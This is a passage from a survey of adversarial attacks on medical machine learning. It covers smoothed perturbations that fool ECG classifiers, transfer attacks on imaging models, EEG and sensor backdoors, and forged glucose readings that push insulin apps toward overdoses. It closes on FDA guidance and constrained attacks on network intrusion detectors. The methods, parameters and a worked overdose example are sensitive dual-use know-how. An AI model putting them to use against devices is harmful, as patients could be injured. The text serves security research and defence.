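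Clinicians can notice the artefacts that PGD leaves in heart recordings. Han and colleagues showed one medical specialist and one specialist in the heart's electrical activity 100 pairs of recordings, each containing an original and a version altered with PGD. On average, the two clinicians identified the altered recording in 95% of the pairs.

A lower ε would make the jumps smaller, but it would also weaken attacks of every other shape. Suppose ε is 10 microvolts and the device takes 300 samples a second. An attack could then add a jump of 20 microvolts within 1/300 of a second, but it could not raise the whole trace by 11 microvolts, even though that would leave the shape unchanged.

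### Smoothing the change

Han and colleagues kept the limit but forced the change to be smooth. Their attacker searches over a sequence θ, which has one value per sample, and adds a blurred version of it to the recording:

x′ = x + (1/m) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ).

The symbol ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a set of s weights that add up to 1 and get smaller on both sides of the centre. The weight at a distance of j samples from the centre is

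wⱼ = exp(−j²/2σ²) / Σₖ exp(−k²/2σ²),

where the sum runs over all s positions. A larger σ spreads the weights more evenly. The experiments averaged the results of five kernels, which covered 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and had σ values of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10.

The narrowest kernel has weights of about 0.054, 0.244, 0.403, 0.244 and 0.054. If θ alternates between 10 and −10 microvolts, positive and negative neighbours nearly cancel, and the kernel reduces each peak to about 0.2 microvolts. If θ rises and falls gradually, with values of 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 microvolts, the peak is still about 6.5 microvolts after smoothing.

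Smoothing a finished attack could therefore erase much of it. Han and colleagues instead ran PGD on θ, computing the gradient through the smoothing step so that the search favoured changes that smoothing would not erase. They started with 20 ordinary PGD steps on the recording and then took 40 steps on θ, with ε = 10 throughout. Since the weights add up to 1, the smoothed change also stays within ε.

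The recordings came from a public competition held in 2017 and comprise 8,528 single-lead ECGs, each between 9 and about 60 seconds long. Of these, 5,076 show a normal rhythm, 758 show atrial fibrillation, 2,415 show another rhythm and 279 are mostly noise. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke and heart failure. Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer neural network that had won the competition. They trained it on 90% of the recordings, and its average accuracy on the rest was 88%. They tried to make the network label atrial fibrillation as normal, and accepted any wrong label for the other recordings.

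The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. This implies a robust accuracy of about 23% (0.88 × 0.26). In one example, the network went from 100% confidence in atrial fibrillation to 100% confidence in a normal rhythm.

The same two clinicians judged whether each original and its smoothed adversarial version belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 of 250 pairs, so the correct class had almost always stayed the same. In a separate test with 100 pairs, they identified the smoothed example 62% of the time on average (65% for the heart specialist and 59% for the other clinician), compared with 95% for standard PGD. Guessing would give 50%, so smoothing hid most signs of tampering but probably not all, although the paper calls the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. The test also had only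 two readers, which is a small sample.

Starting from one adversarial ECG, Han and colleagues added random noise, smoothed the result and repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified all 1,000 new versions. Joining the left half of one version to the right half of another, at a point where the two curves crossed, also produced adversarial examples. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reproduce every sample exactly, and a little sensor noise may not spoil the attack.

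*Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2020. *CPR* (2025), which proposes a heart classifier defended against such attacks, still described smoothed changes as a severe threat.

### Measuring how jagged a change is

Chen and colleagues left the change free to take any shape but penalised jagged ones. Their measure is the variance of the differences between neighbouring points of the perturbation δ:

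d(δ) = Var(δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δₙ − δₙ₋₁).

The attack then minimises d(δ) + c · f(x + δ), where f is the Carlini–Wagner term that reaches zero once the model gives the label the attacker wants.

The table applies the measure to four invented perturbations of five points each. All four have the same largest change, 10 microvolts.

| Shape | Values (microvolts) | Euclidean length | Differences between neighbours | Variance of the differences |
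|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth bump | 0, 5, 10, 5, 0 | 12.2 | 5, 5, −5, −5 | 25 |
| Jagged | 0, 5, −10, 5, 0 | 12.2 | 5, −15, 15, −5 | 125 |
| Constant shift | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 22.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 10, −10, 10, −10, 10 | 22.4 | −20, 20, −20, 20 | 400 |

The bump and the jagged change differ only in the sign of the middle value. The largest change and the Euclidean length are the same for both, but the variance is five times as high for the jagged one. Those two measures are also equal for the constant shift and the alternating pattern, even though the two would look completely different on an ECG.

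The measure gives any constant perturbation a score of zero, however large it is. A straight slope also scores zero, since all its differences are equal, although Chen and colleagues say that only a constant shift does. To account for size, they also tested a version that adds 0.01 times the perturbation's squared Euclidean length. They kept the mean and variance of the altered recording fixed so that the model's standard rescaling of its input would not remove the change.

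They had first considered dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two curves after stretching them along the time axis. It agrees better with human judgements of similarity than Euclidean distance does. But even a version suited to gradient methods took about 12 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for the variance measure, and one attack needs hundreds of steps.

ECGadv's first scenario involves someone with access to the recording, such as a cardiologist who exaggerates a patient's symptoms for an insurance claim, or a hacker who intercepts uploads from a home monitor. Either could substitute another person's ECG, but ECGs are distinctive enough to identify people, so a comparison with the patient's earlier recordings could expose the swap. Subtly altering the patient's own ECG preserves these identifying features.

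Chen and colleagues attacked a publicly available 34-layer network, using recordings from the same competition that Han and colleagues used. They attacked only recordings that the network had classified correctly, and tried to change each of the four classes into each of the others. With Euclidean length as the measure, success rates for the 12 combinations ranged from 95% to 100%. With the variance measure, 11 combinations reached 100% and the other reached 99.72%. We can't compare these rates with the 74% in Han and colleagues' study, because ECGadv places no upper limit on the change in this scenario and searches for the smoothest change that works.

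People without medical training generally preferred the smooth examples. Fifty-seven online workers compared sets of three ECGs, each with an original and two altered versions, and chose the altered version closer to the original. Five workers judged each set, and in 81% of cases the majority chose the version based on the variance measure over the one based on Euclidean length.

Three cardiologists then classified 48 recordings in random order: 12 originals and three altered versions of each. All three gave every altered recording the same diagnosis as its original, even the versions made with Euclidean length, which had small, repeated peaks that almost never occur in a real heart rhythm. Because the diagnoses were the same for every version, the test doesn't show that the smoother alterations were harder to notice. The cardiologists did notice changes, which they thought might be instrument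 noise. They relied mainly on the intervals between heartbeats, and most of the alterations fell in the valleys of the trace.

### Adding a signal to a live recording

An attacker near the patient may be able to use electromagnetic interference to add a signal to the sensor's wiring. This attacker does not know exactly when the recording starts and has to compute the signal in advance from other ECGs. The device also filters slow drift and the 50 or 60 Hz mains hum out of its input.

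Chen and colleagues built these obstacles into the search:

minimise E[D(t(x′), t(x))] + c · E[−log P(y* | t(x′))], with x′ = x + h(p).

Here p is the injected signal, h is a filter that removes frequencies below 0.05 Hz and at 50 and 60 Hz, and t is a random shift in time. E is the average over many shifts, D measures the distance between the two recordings, and P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, y*. The search also keeps the average distance above a minimum, because a larger change is more likely to work after a shift and on ECGs the attacker has never seen.

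The team computed ten perturbations for each of the 12 combinations of classes. They added each one to 100 randomly chosen recordings of the original class at 200 random time shifts. They then repeated the test with a second, more realistic set of filters. Average success rates ranged from 97.45% to 100%. For recordings of atrial fibrillation altered to look normal, the rate was at least 99.96% with either set.

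Chen and colleagues tested the attacks only on a computer because they had no patient simulator, a device that produces artificial heart signals. In a physical attack, transmission through the air could distort the signal in ways that shifts and filters do not reproduce. The cardiologists saw only examples from the first scenario, so their answers don't show whether a doctor would overlook the injected signals.

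The main test altered all 30 seconds of a recording. When the team shortened the altered section in stages to 5 seconds, the attack's success rate fell considerably in most cases. It fell little in several cases where the attacker wanted the label "other rhythm", possibly because that class covers so many different patterns. It also fell more slowly for atrial fibrillation, perhaps because a short stretch of fibrillation is enough for the model to apply that label to the whole recording.

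### Medical images

In an image, a budget of ε = 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two of its 256 levels. Doctors look at areas of colour or brightness in an image, so a jump between neighbouring pixels is less conspicuous than a jump in the line of an ECG. A limit on each pixel is therefore a more reasonable guide to visibility than a limit on each point of an ECG. It still doesn't account for where the change falls, and a few grey levels could matter more at the edge of a tumour than in the background.

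An early test within smart healthcare research used photographs of skin moles. In *Addressing Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Smart Healthcare Perspectives*, Selvakkumar, Pal and Jadidi (2021) took a network trained on everyday photographs and adapted it to separate benign moles from malignant ones. They then applied FGSM to 300 test images. Accuracy fell from 88% to 11%, and the network missed 132 of the 150 malignant moles, up from 20. They give no perturbation budget in their description of the attack, so the result is hard to compare with others.

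In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of transfer between imaging models, using tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They used seven attacks with budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Four of their seven models were convolutional networks, which build up an image from local patterns, and three were vision transformers, which also relate distant parts of an image to each other. They tested transfer only between models of the same type.

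Adversarial examples transferred between different convolutional networks with a mean success rate of 72% to 82.4%, depending on the pair, and between transformers with a rate of 91.1% to 93.4%. Raising the perturbation budget sixteenfold made almost no difference, with success between convolutional networks staying between 75.5% and 79%.

These figures are weak evidence of transfer between working medical models. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on medical images. They also counted every wrong label after the attack as a success, even if the model was already wrong. A model that guesses at random among nine types of tissue is wrong 89% of the time without any attack. Such errors would explain why the budget hardly mattered, and why transformers reached a 100% attack success rate on chest X-rays.

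Comparisons between attacks on the same models are more informative, because the same initial errors affect them all. An attack that combined the gradients of several models had a 92.3% success rate on models it was not computed on, while the six other methods had rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. This gap suggests an attacker gains from using several substitute models.

### One change for many heart recordings

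Research on heart and brain signals offers better evidence of transfer, because the target models have learned the medical task. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, computed a single perturbation v to add to every ECG:

maximise E[L(f(x + v), y)] over permitted changes v,

where E is the average over all recordings in the collection. An attacker can prepare such a universal perturbation once and use it without seeing the next patient's ECG.

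Jia and Liao describe 10 microvolts as a typical limit on changes to the signal in ECG research, but found it too small for a universal attack because heart signals differ so much between people. They allowed 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and one chest lead, and 0.2 millivolts in the other chest leads, 10 to 20 times the typical limit. To keep the change plausible, they restricted it to frequencies below 15 Hz and smoothed the gradient over about 50 milliseconds at each step. They compared this with another universal attack that had limits of the same size, filtering its perturbation only after computing it.

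| Target model and data | Success with smoothing during the search (%) | Success with filtering afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network used to compute the change | 82.46 | 80.27 |
| Residual network, same data | 58.09 | 16.60 |
| Hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, same data | 30.95 | 34.78 |
| Convolutional network, CPSC2018 data | 29.20 | 25.26 |
| Convolutional network, Chapman-Shaoxing data | 35.38 | 31.12 |

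Smoothing during the search made a large difference only for the residual network, a type with shortcut connections between its layers. On the hybrid model, it did slightly worse than filtering afterwards. Three of the four transfer results are between 29% and 36%. These rates are far below the success rate on the original network, but still high for a single change not tailored to the individual patient.

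Jia and Liao's attacks did not target any particular label, but 90.2% of the successful ones produced a diagnosis of heart attack. The perturbation raised the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike, which is a recognised sign of a heart attack. This makes it less clear that the altered recordings are adversarial examples. The patient has not had a heart attack, so the correct diagnosis is unchanged. But a cardiologist who sees only the altered trace might reasonably diagnose one, and the recording would then fail the same-class test that Han and colleagues gave their clinicians.

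Jia and Liao consider this an advantage for the attacker, since it could fool the doctor as well as the model. They report that cardiologists found changes below 0.2 millivolts in the chest leads plausible, but don't give the number of cardiologists or any error rates. They say a stricter cutoff of 5 Hz makes the change invisible.

A small change is even harder to define on a wearable, because a person's ECG varies with exercise. For *Detection of Intelligent Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Signals Using Hybrid Machine Learning* (2025), researchers recorded 54 people during seven activities, including sitting, climbing stairs and running, and simulated tampering lasting less than a second. An alteration that looks odd in a resting ECG may be much less noticeable in one taken during a run.

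### Brain and movement signals

Electroencephalograms (EEGs) record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Developers of EEG software can download a public encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of features, and build a private model on top of it. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, showed that an attacker can exploit the public encoder without querying the private model.

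The attacker needs a few labelled EEGs for the same task, 20 per class in the main experiments, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the labelled EEGs through the public encoder. Rescale the features so that those which vary most within a class do not dominate, and average them to obtain a typical feature list p_c for each class c.
2. Run the target EEG through the encoder, rescale its features in the same way to obtain z, and score each class by the similarity s_c = cos(z, p_c).
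3. Compute the loss −log(exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_c)), where y is the correct class and the sum covers all classes. Then take one FGSM step to increase it.

The perturbation budget was 0.1, with each EEG channel scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Cong and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of each class that a model labels correctly, averaged across classes. It fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points across 36 combinations of task, encoder and training method. An attack that shifted the encoder's features without using labels lowered it by only 5.9 points.

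One of the three tasks was detecting epileptic seizures, with 29,840 four-second windows from 23 patients. When the developer had trained only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged encoder, the attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 28.1 points over the six seizure experiments. In the worst case, balanced accuracy fell from 65.4% to 7.2%, while random noise had almost no effect. When the developer had retrained the whole model, the average drop was 8.6 points.

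The main experiments may favour the attacker, because the 20 labelled EEGs per class came from the same dataset as the private model's training data. The attack still worked with EEGs from a different dataset, lowering balanced accuracy by an average of 16.7 points in a task where people imagined moving parts of their body. Cong and colleagues altered only digital recordings and report no test with clinicians. They also limited the change to each sample, and this kind of limit leads to square-wave artefacts in ECGs.

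Other attacks on EEGs use a change prepared in advance, as SCAR does. Some people who cannot speak or move can type with a speller, which uses their EEG to identify the character they are looking at. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, describes an attack on two types of speller. Adding tiny fixed templates to the EEG made the spellers output any character the attacker chose. The attacker can start adding the template as soon as a recording begins, without first analysing the user's signal.

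Recent work on movement sensors has concentrated on backdoors. The attacker usually poisons the training data so that the model learns to respond to a hidden pattern, called a trigger, and then adds the trigger to a recording to get the label they want. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, report that such attacks succeed with small changes to data from the motion sensors used to recognise activities and identify people by their walk. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, created the poisoned data with a diffusion model, a type of generative network, and their attack succeeded with a backdoor injection rate of 10%. These attacks require access to the training data or to the model that generates them, which someone who only intercepts a patient's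 readings would not have.

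## Altered glucose readings and insulin doses

When an app or a pump uses a glucose forecast to set an insulin dose, a forecast that is too high may cause the patient to receive unnecessary insulin, and blood glucose can fall to a life-threatening level within hours. If the forecast is too low, the patient may receive too little insulin and blood glucose may stay high, which usually does damage more slowly.

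### The system and the attacker's access

In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues attacked a simulated version of the glucose system described earlier. A continuous monitor sends its readings to the phone over Bluetooth. A neural network on the server uses these readings and records of meals and insulin doses to forecast glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app recommends a dose based on the forecast.

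The team based the system on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app that works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor. Because its maker keeps the algorithm confidential, they used a public forecasting model instead. It is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information from one point in a series to the next. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks, with about 10,000 readings per person for training and 2,500 for testing. The team tested a separate model for each patient and one trained on all six.

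The attacker can change only the continuous glucose monitor's readings, by exploiting known weaknesses in Bluetooth. A compromised phone also lets the attacker see records of meals, insulin doses and finger-prick readings. The pump and the server are secure, and the attacker doesn't know the forecasting model's structure or parameters.

Elnawawy and colleagues worked with recorded data and relied on earlier research for the Bluetooth weaknesses. They knew of no real attack on such a system, but some laboratory evidence suggests that the access is realistic. Niu and Lam's review of 76 studies, *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), describes a 2017 experiment that showed how to forge readings from a Dexcom G4 monitor, whose radio protocol used no cryptography. *ROAST* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can alter several vital signs and keep them consistent with one another.

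### How the attack finds false readings

The team used the Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit (URET), a general-purpose program for generating adversarial inputs. URET starts from real data and a list of permitted changes, such as raising or replacing a reading. It searches for a sequence of changes that produces the desired error within the user's limits, using the model's loss to identify the most promising candidates.

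This search requires a stronger attacker than the label "black-box" may suggest, because the attacker needs a forecast for each candidate to compute the loss, either from the real service or from a good substitute model.

The altered readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. Elnawawy and colleagues count glucose as high above the lower limits, and 499 is the highest reading in the dataset. The program also had to treat missing readings as missing, so that the model would not process a gap as a glucose level of zero.

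These limits require large changes. A true reading of 90 mg/dL must rise by at least 35 if the patient is fasting and by at least 90 after a meal. For a true reading of 65, the minimum increases are 60 and 115.

The limits also apply to each reading separately. The paper describes no limit on the difference between neighbouring readings, so the false series could jump from 65 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes, much faster than glucose normally rises. Such a series may not be feasible even though each value in it is possible.

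### Differences between patients

An attack succeeded if the model forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low. The table shows the patients with the lowest and highest attack success rates.

| True glucose | Situation | Lowest success rate (%) | Highest success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4 (patient 2) | 100 (patient 5) |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2 (patient 2) | 97.9 (patient 5) |
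| Low | Fasting | 72.4 (patient 3) | 100 (patient 5) |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0 (patient 3) | 100 (patient 5) |

Attack success rates were consistently higher for fasting patients. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute this to the smaller changes that the fasting limits require. But the forecast also has to rise less, since it only has to exceed 125 mg/dL instead of 180 mg/dL.

The lower threshold also makes some of the fasting successes less alarming. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and King (2024) count 70 to 180 mg/dL as in range in *GlucOS*, a poster on an automated insulin system. A forecast of 130 for a patient at 110 would count as a successful attack but might add little or no insulin. Even without an attack, the models had a typical error of about 18 mg/dL, so a patient at 120 would sometimes get a forecast above 125.

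The team suggested that some patients' richer histories had produced more robust models. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 12 patients, found that the less vulnerable patients tended to have a higher ratio of normal to abnormal readings. Perhaps a model trained on many high glucose readings is more likely to forecast high glucose. Twelve patients are too few to be conclusive, but vulnerability varied enough between them that an average would be misleading. The same team later used these differences to choose training data for a detector.

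### From a low reading to a harmful dose

A hypothetical patient's glucose is 65 mg/dL two hours after lunch and falling slowly. Without an attack, the model forecasts that it will be 60 mg/dL in half an hour. If an attacker replaces the latest readings with values between 190 and 230 mg/dL, the forecast becomes 235 mg/dL.

Suppose the app aims for 110 mg/dL and assumes that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Its recommended dose is

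dose = (forecast − 110) / 50, or zero if the result is negative.

The correct forecast of 60 mg/dL leads to no insulin dose. The false forecast leads to a dose of (235 − 110)/50 = 2.5 units, enough to lower glucose by 125 mg/dL in a patient whose glucose is only 65 and who needs sugar. A patient who feels shaky might check with a finger-prick test, but one who is asleep would not.

Researchers usually judge forecasts by the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, or by the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign of each error. Suppose the test data contain 2,500 forecasts, each normally wrong by 18 mg/dL, and the attacker spoils three of them by 175 mg/dL. The RMSE becomes

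√[(2,497 × 18² + 3 × 175²) / 2,500] ≈ 19.0 mg/dL.

The attack raises the mean absolute error only from 18.0 to 18.2. The largest RMSE among the unattacked models of Elnawawy and colleagues was about 21 mg/dL, so this patient's forecasts under attack would look better than another patient's did on genuine data. The RMSE in their experiment rose much more clearly, but a real attacker may need to cause only one bad dose.

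Both measures also ignore direction. *Learning from the Good Ones* therefore multiplies the squared change in the forecast by a severity weight:

R = S × (y − f(x))²,

where y is the forecast without the attack, f(x) is the forecast under attack, and S depends on how the patient's apparent state changes. The table applies this formula to four invented changes of 175 mg/dL each.

| Forecast without attack | Forecast under attack | Squared change | Weight S | Risk R |
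|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (low) | 235 (high) | 30,625 | 64 | 1,960,000 |
| 110 (normal) | 285 (high) | 30,625 | 32 | 980,000 |
| 235 (high) | 60 (low) | 30,625 | 8 | 245,000 |
| 285 (high) | 110 (normal) | 30,625 | 4 | 122,500 |

The order of the weights is reasonable, but the exact numbers are arbitrary because the team had no specialists to set them. The published weights also leave out changes within one state. A forecast that moves from 190 to 400 mg/dL remains "high", but in the hypothetical app that change would add 4.2 units of insulin to the dose.

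Even without an attacker, average error can be a poor measure of how well a glucose forecast will work in practice. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) reports that forecasts can predict the opposite of insulin's real effect or favour poor actions. It proposes tests closer to clinical use, such as how much warning a model gives and how its forecast responds to a change in insulin.

### Adversarial examples or false data injection?

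Researchers use both "adversarial" and "false data injection" to describe this kind of attack. Elnawawy and colleagues call their false readings adversarial and the method an evasion attack. The teams of Mitra and Hallajiyan, which share members with Elnawawy's, write about false data injection. Niu and Lam classify the 2024 attack as false data injection targeted at a specific model.

The false readings fit the definition of an adversarial example used so far. Someone alters them on purpose, the model gives a wrong forecast, and the patient's real glucose has not changed. The definition doesn't require the change to be small. The program also tunes the readings against a model, whereas Hasan and colleagues inject fixed spikes and drifts.

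The model may be working properly even when an attack succeeds. If a patient's readings really were between 190 and 230 mg/dL, a forecast of 235 would be sensible, and a doctor who saw the same readings might also recommend insulin. A trivial forecaster that repeats the latest reading contains no neural network, yet it would forecast a value above 125 every time an attacker raised that reading above 125. The fasting attack succeeded against patient 2's network 67.4% of the time, so the network did better than this forecaster would.

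Elnawawy and colleagues do not report a comparison between their tuned readings and untuned false readings of the same size. If adding 100 mg/dL to every reading worked as well, the search would add nothing. The size of the changes suggests that their attack is mostly false data injection.

The best defence depends on the size of the change. If a tiny change causes a large error, engineers can try to make the model less sensitive, for instance through adversarial training. This suits large changes much less well, because a model that ignores a false rise from 65 to 200 mg/dL may also ignore a real one. Better options for large changes are verifying where the readings came from, comparing them with a finger-prick test or a second sensor, or limiting the dose. But a second sensor would not reveal a change of 1 or 2 mg/dL, since two genuine sensors often disagree by more than that.

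Niu and Lam describe a clearer adversarial attack from 2021, in which Kashyap and colleagues searched for the smallest input changes that would alter a neural network's output. The search took as little as 60 milliseconds, so an attacker could finish it between two glucose readings. Random changes shifted the output by 10 to 20 mg/dL.

### Artificial-pancreas controllers

An artificial pancreas sets the insulin dose without waiting for the patient. It reads the glucose monitor, calculates a dose and sends it to the pump, then repeats this with the next reading. Any error in a dose therefore affects the patient's later glucose level and the doses calculated from it.

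In *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024) tested RL4BG, a controller that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. They simulated severe sensor failures and subtle, prolonged ones, either of which could arise by accident or through an attack.

According to Niu and Lam, a false reading of 400 mg/dL led to a hypoglycaemic failure rate of over 40% within a few hours. The attack resembles ordinary false data injection, because any controller that acts on such a reading will give too much insulin.

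More surprisingly, altering readings by only 1 mg/dL up or down did disproportionate harm over time. A simple controller that aims for 110 mg/dL and always reads 1 mg/dL too high should settle at about 109, which is harmless. Ordinary sensor errors are also much larger than 1 mg/dL. The harm therefore suggests a weakness in the learned controller. These small changes also fit the definition of an adversarial example much better than the 400 mg/dL reading does.

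Niu and Lam rate the access needed for these attacks as high because the attacker must know or estimate the controller's weights. A constant reading of 400 would not require that knowledge, so the rating matters mainly for the subtle attack. The results don't apply directly to the automated insulin systems on sale in 2025, in which Mitra and colleagues found no machine learning. In an updated account, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026) call for adversarial training before anyone uses reinforcement-learning controllers in medicine.

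Existing pumps limit the size and rate of doses, which gives some protection. The Medtronic 780G also stops insulin when glucose falls below a threshold, but a false high reading would prevent this. Niu and Lam cite research on doses that stay within general safety limits but harm a particular patient. GlucOS uses a conservative model to limit the doses that a machine-learning model can give. One person used it for two and a half months, and it was tested in simulation against a malicious dosing algorithm. False glucose readings are a different threat because they could cause errors in both models.

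### What risk assessments miss

Elnawawy and colleagues argue that common risk assessment methods examine components separately and overlook how weaknesses combine. For example, suppose an attacker can change readings on a glucose meter and read, but not alter, data on the patient's phone. The phone data shows when the patient ate and took insulin, which helps the attacker choose believable readings. An assessor who looks at the phone alone may still consider the risk low.

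They examined four methods developed for software or engineering in general:

- DREAD scores a threat by factors such as likely damage and the number of users affected. It doesn't show how a weak glucose meter endangers the rest of the system.
- STRIDE sorts threats into six types. Every way of altering a reading comes under "tampering", with no detail about how the attacker did it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis studies how each part can fail, but gives little insight into how false data from one part affect the model's forecasts.
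- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software weaknesses. It could give a loss of service the same score in an insulin system as in a web application.

They also criticised FDA guidance for concentrating on communication between devices and computer networks. Electromagnetic interference can alter a glucose reading even if the meter has no network connection.

Public documents suggest that many manufacturers of medical devices with machine learning did not assess security adequately. Elnawawy and colleagues found that over 80% of these manufacturers gave no information about security assessment or used inadequate methods. Mitra and colleagues put the figure at over 65% of devices in April 2025 and found that recent summaries mention security more often. Both figures come from public documents, so they exclude any unpublished security work.

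Hallajiyan and colleagues built their tool, SAMD, to fill part of this gap. It treats every connected component as a possible source of false data and uses language models to draft attack scenarios while a device is still in design. It looks for known vulnerabilities, so it can't find weaknesses that nobody has reported.

### What the FDA now asks for

Elnawawy and colleagues cite guidance with the title of the FDA's 2014 document, which is no longer current. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, addresses several of their objections. It covers devices with no network connection and recommends that manufacturers model threats to the whole system, including other devices that connect to it. For hospital networks, it suggests assuming that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages. It also recommends testing whether an attacker could combine several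 vulnerabilities.

Under the guidance, manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data can't reliably predict the probability of an attack. They may not know which glucose meter a patient will connect, so they should plan for the least secure conditions they expect.

Two of the guidance's recommendations apply directly to the glucose attack. Manufacturers should consider adding their own protection to Bluetooth connections in case Bluetooth itself has a flaw. They should also provide a way to verify that data are authentic, especially where false data could harm a patient. The guidance gives the link between a continuous glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump as an example.

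Authentication would make it much harder to alter readings on the way to the phone. It would not help if interference had already changed the measurement at the sensor, since the monitor would then send a false value with a genuine signature. The FDA notes more generally that cryptographic checks verify the integrity of data but not their validity, and recommends checking that values fall within safe limits where appropriate. A range check would still accept the false readings in the 2024 attack if it allowed the full 125 to 499 mg/dL found in real patients. A limit on how fast readings can change might catch a sudden jump, but an attacker could raise the values gradually.

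Most of the guidance is not binding, but US law sets requirements for new applications covering devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Their makers must submit a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities discovered after sale, and must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. A separate 2025 FDA draft, which Mitra and colleagues describe, lists evasion and data poisoning among the risks to devices with AI.

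The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation also requires protection against attacks, but Niu and Lam find its accompanying guidance less detailed than the FDA's. In both the EU and the US, manufacturers choose the method and depth of their threat analysis, subject to review by regulators. Niu and Lam see a need for independent assessment of how well a device withstands attack, and point to the non-profit Diabetes Technology Society's standard for connected diabetes devices as one way to provide it.

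## Altered network traffic

An attacker has less freedom in altering network traffic than in altering a glucose reading, which can be replaced with any number the meter could have produced. An intrusion detection system (IDS) usually works from a table of measurements computed from the traffic, and an altered row matters only if some sequence of packets would produce it.

### From packets to rows

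Connected devices send data in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds details such as the addresses, protocol and length. Most packets also carry a payload, such as a heart-rate reading. A program called a flow exporter groups related packets into a flow, such as everything a bedside monitor and a server exchange in one connection. It computes a row of features for the flow, such as the number of packets, the total number of bytes, the mean packet size and the duration. The detector then labels the row.

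Many different packet sequences produce the same row of features, and many possible rows match no packets. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Traffic Against Deep-Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System in Industrial IoT* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) notes that no one can convert features such as bytes per second back into the original traffic. An attacker who finds a row that fools the detector may therefore have no way to produce traffic that matches it. Images are simpler, because every value the model reads is also a value in the file.

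A feature-space attack changes the numbers in a flow's table row directly, while a traffic-space attack changes the packets from which the exporter computes that row. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack work in feature space when researchers apply them to a table of flows. In practice, only someone who controls the detector's computer could edit a row directly, and that person could turn the detector off instead.

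### Rules for an altered row

A row has to obey several rules before it can describe real traffic:

- Values must lie within a possible range. A duration can't be negative, and a packet on an ordinary network holds no more than about 1,500 bytes.
- Counts are whole numbers, and a flag in a packet header is either 0 or 1.
- Some features depend on others. The total number of bytes equals the number of packets times the mean packet size, and the mean lies between the smallest and largest sizes.
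- The row must follow the protocol. A connection can't use both TCP and UDP, the two main ways of carrying data over the internet, and many services run over only one of them.
- The traffic must still do its job. A flood has to overload its target, and a harmless message has to deliver its reading.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, wrote some of these rules as formulas. Suppose a table has one column each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, a protocol for network tests and error messages. The column for the protocol in use contains 1 and the others contain 0, so

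x_TCP + x_UDP + x_ICMP = 1.

If x_TCP = 1, the service must also run over TCP, as email and remote login do. FGSM does not enforce such constraints and might change the protocol values 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, which do not represent any protocol.

Grini and colleagues ran seven standard adversarial attacks against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old network traffic dataset with no medical data. They altered only the records of network attacks, then discarded every altered record that broke a validity rule. Up to 80.3% of an adversarial attack's examples were invalid. Removing them reduced the measured severity of most adversarial attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. FGSM and PGD were poorly suited to the task because they change nearly every feature.

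These figures show that unconstrained tests exaggerate the danger. Discarding invalid examples afterwards probably understates it, because a determined attacker would build the rules into the search, as Han and colleagues did with smoothing in their search for altered heart recordings.

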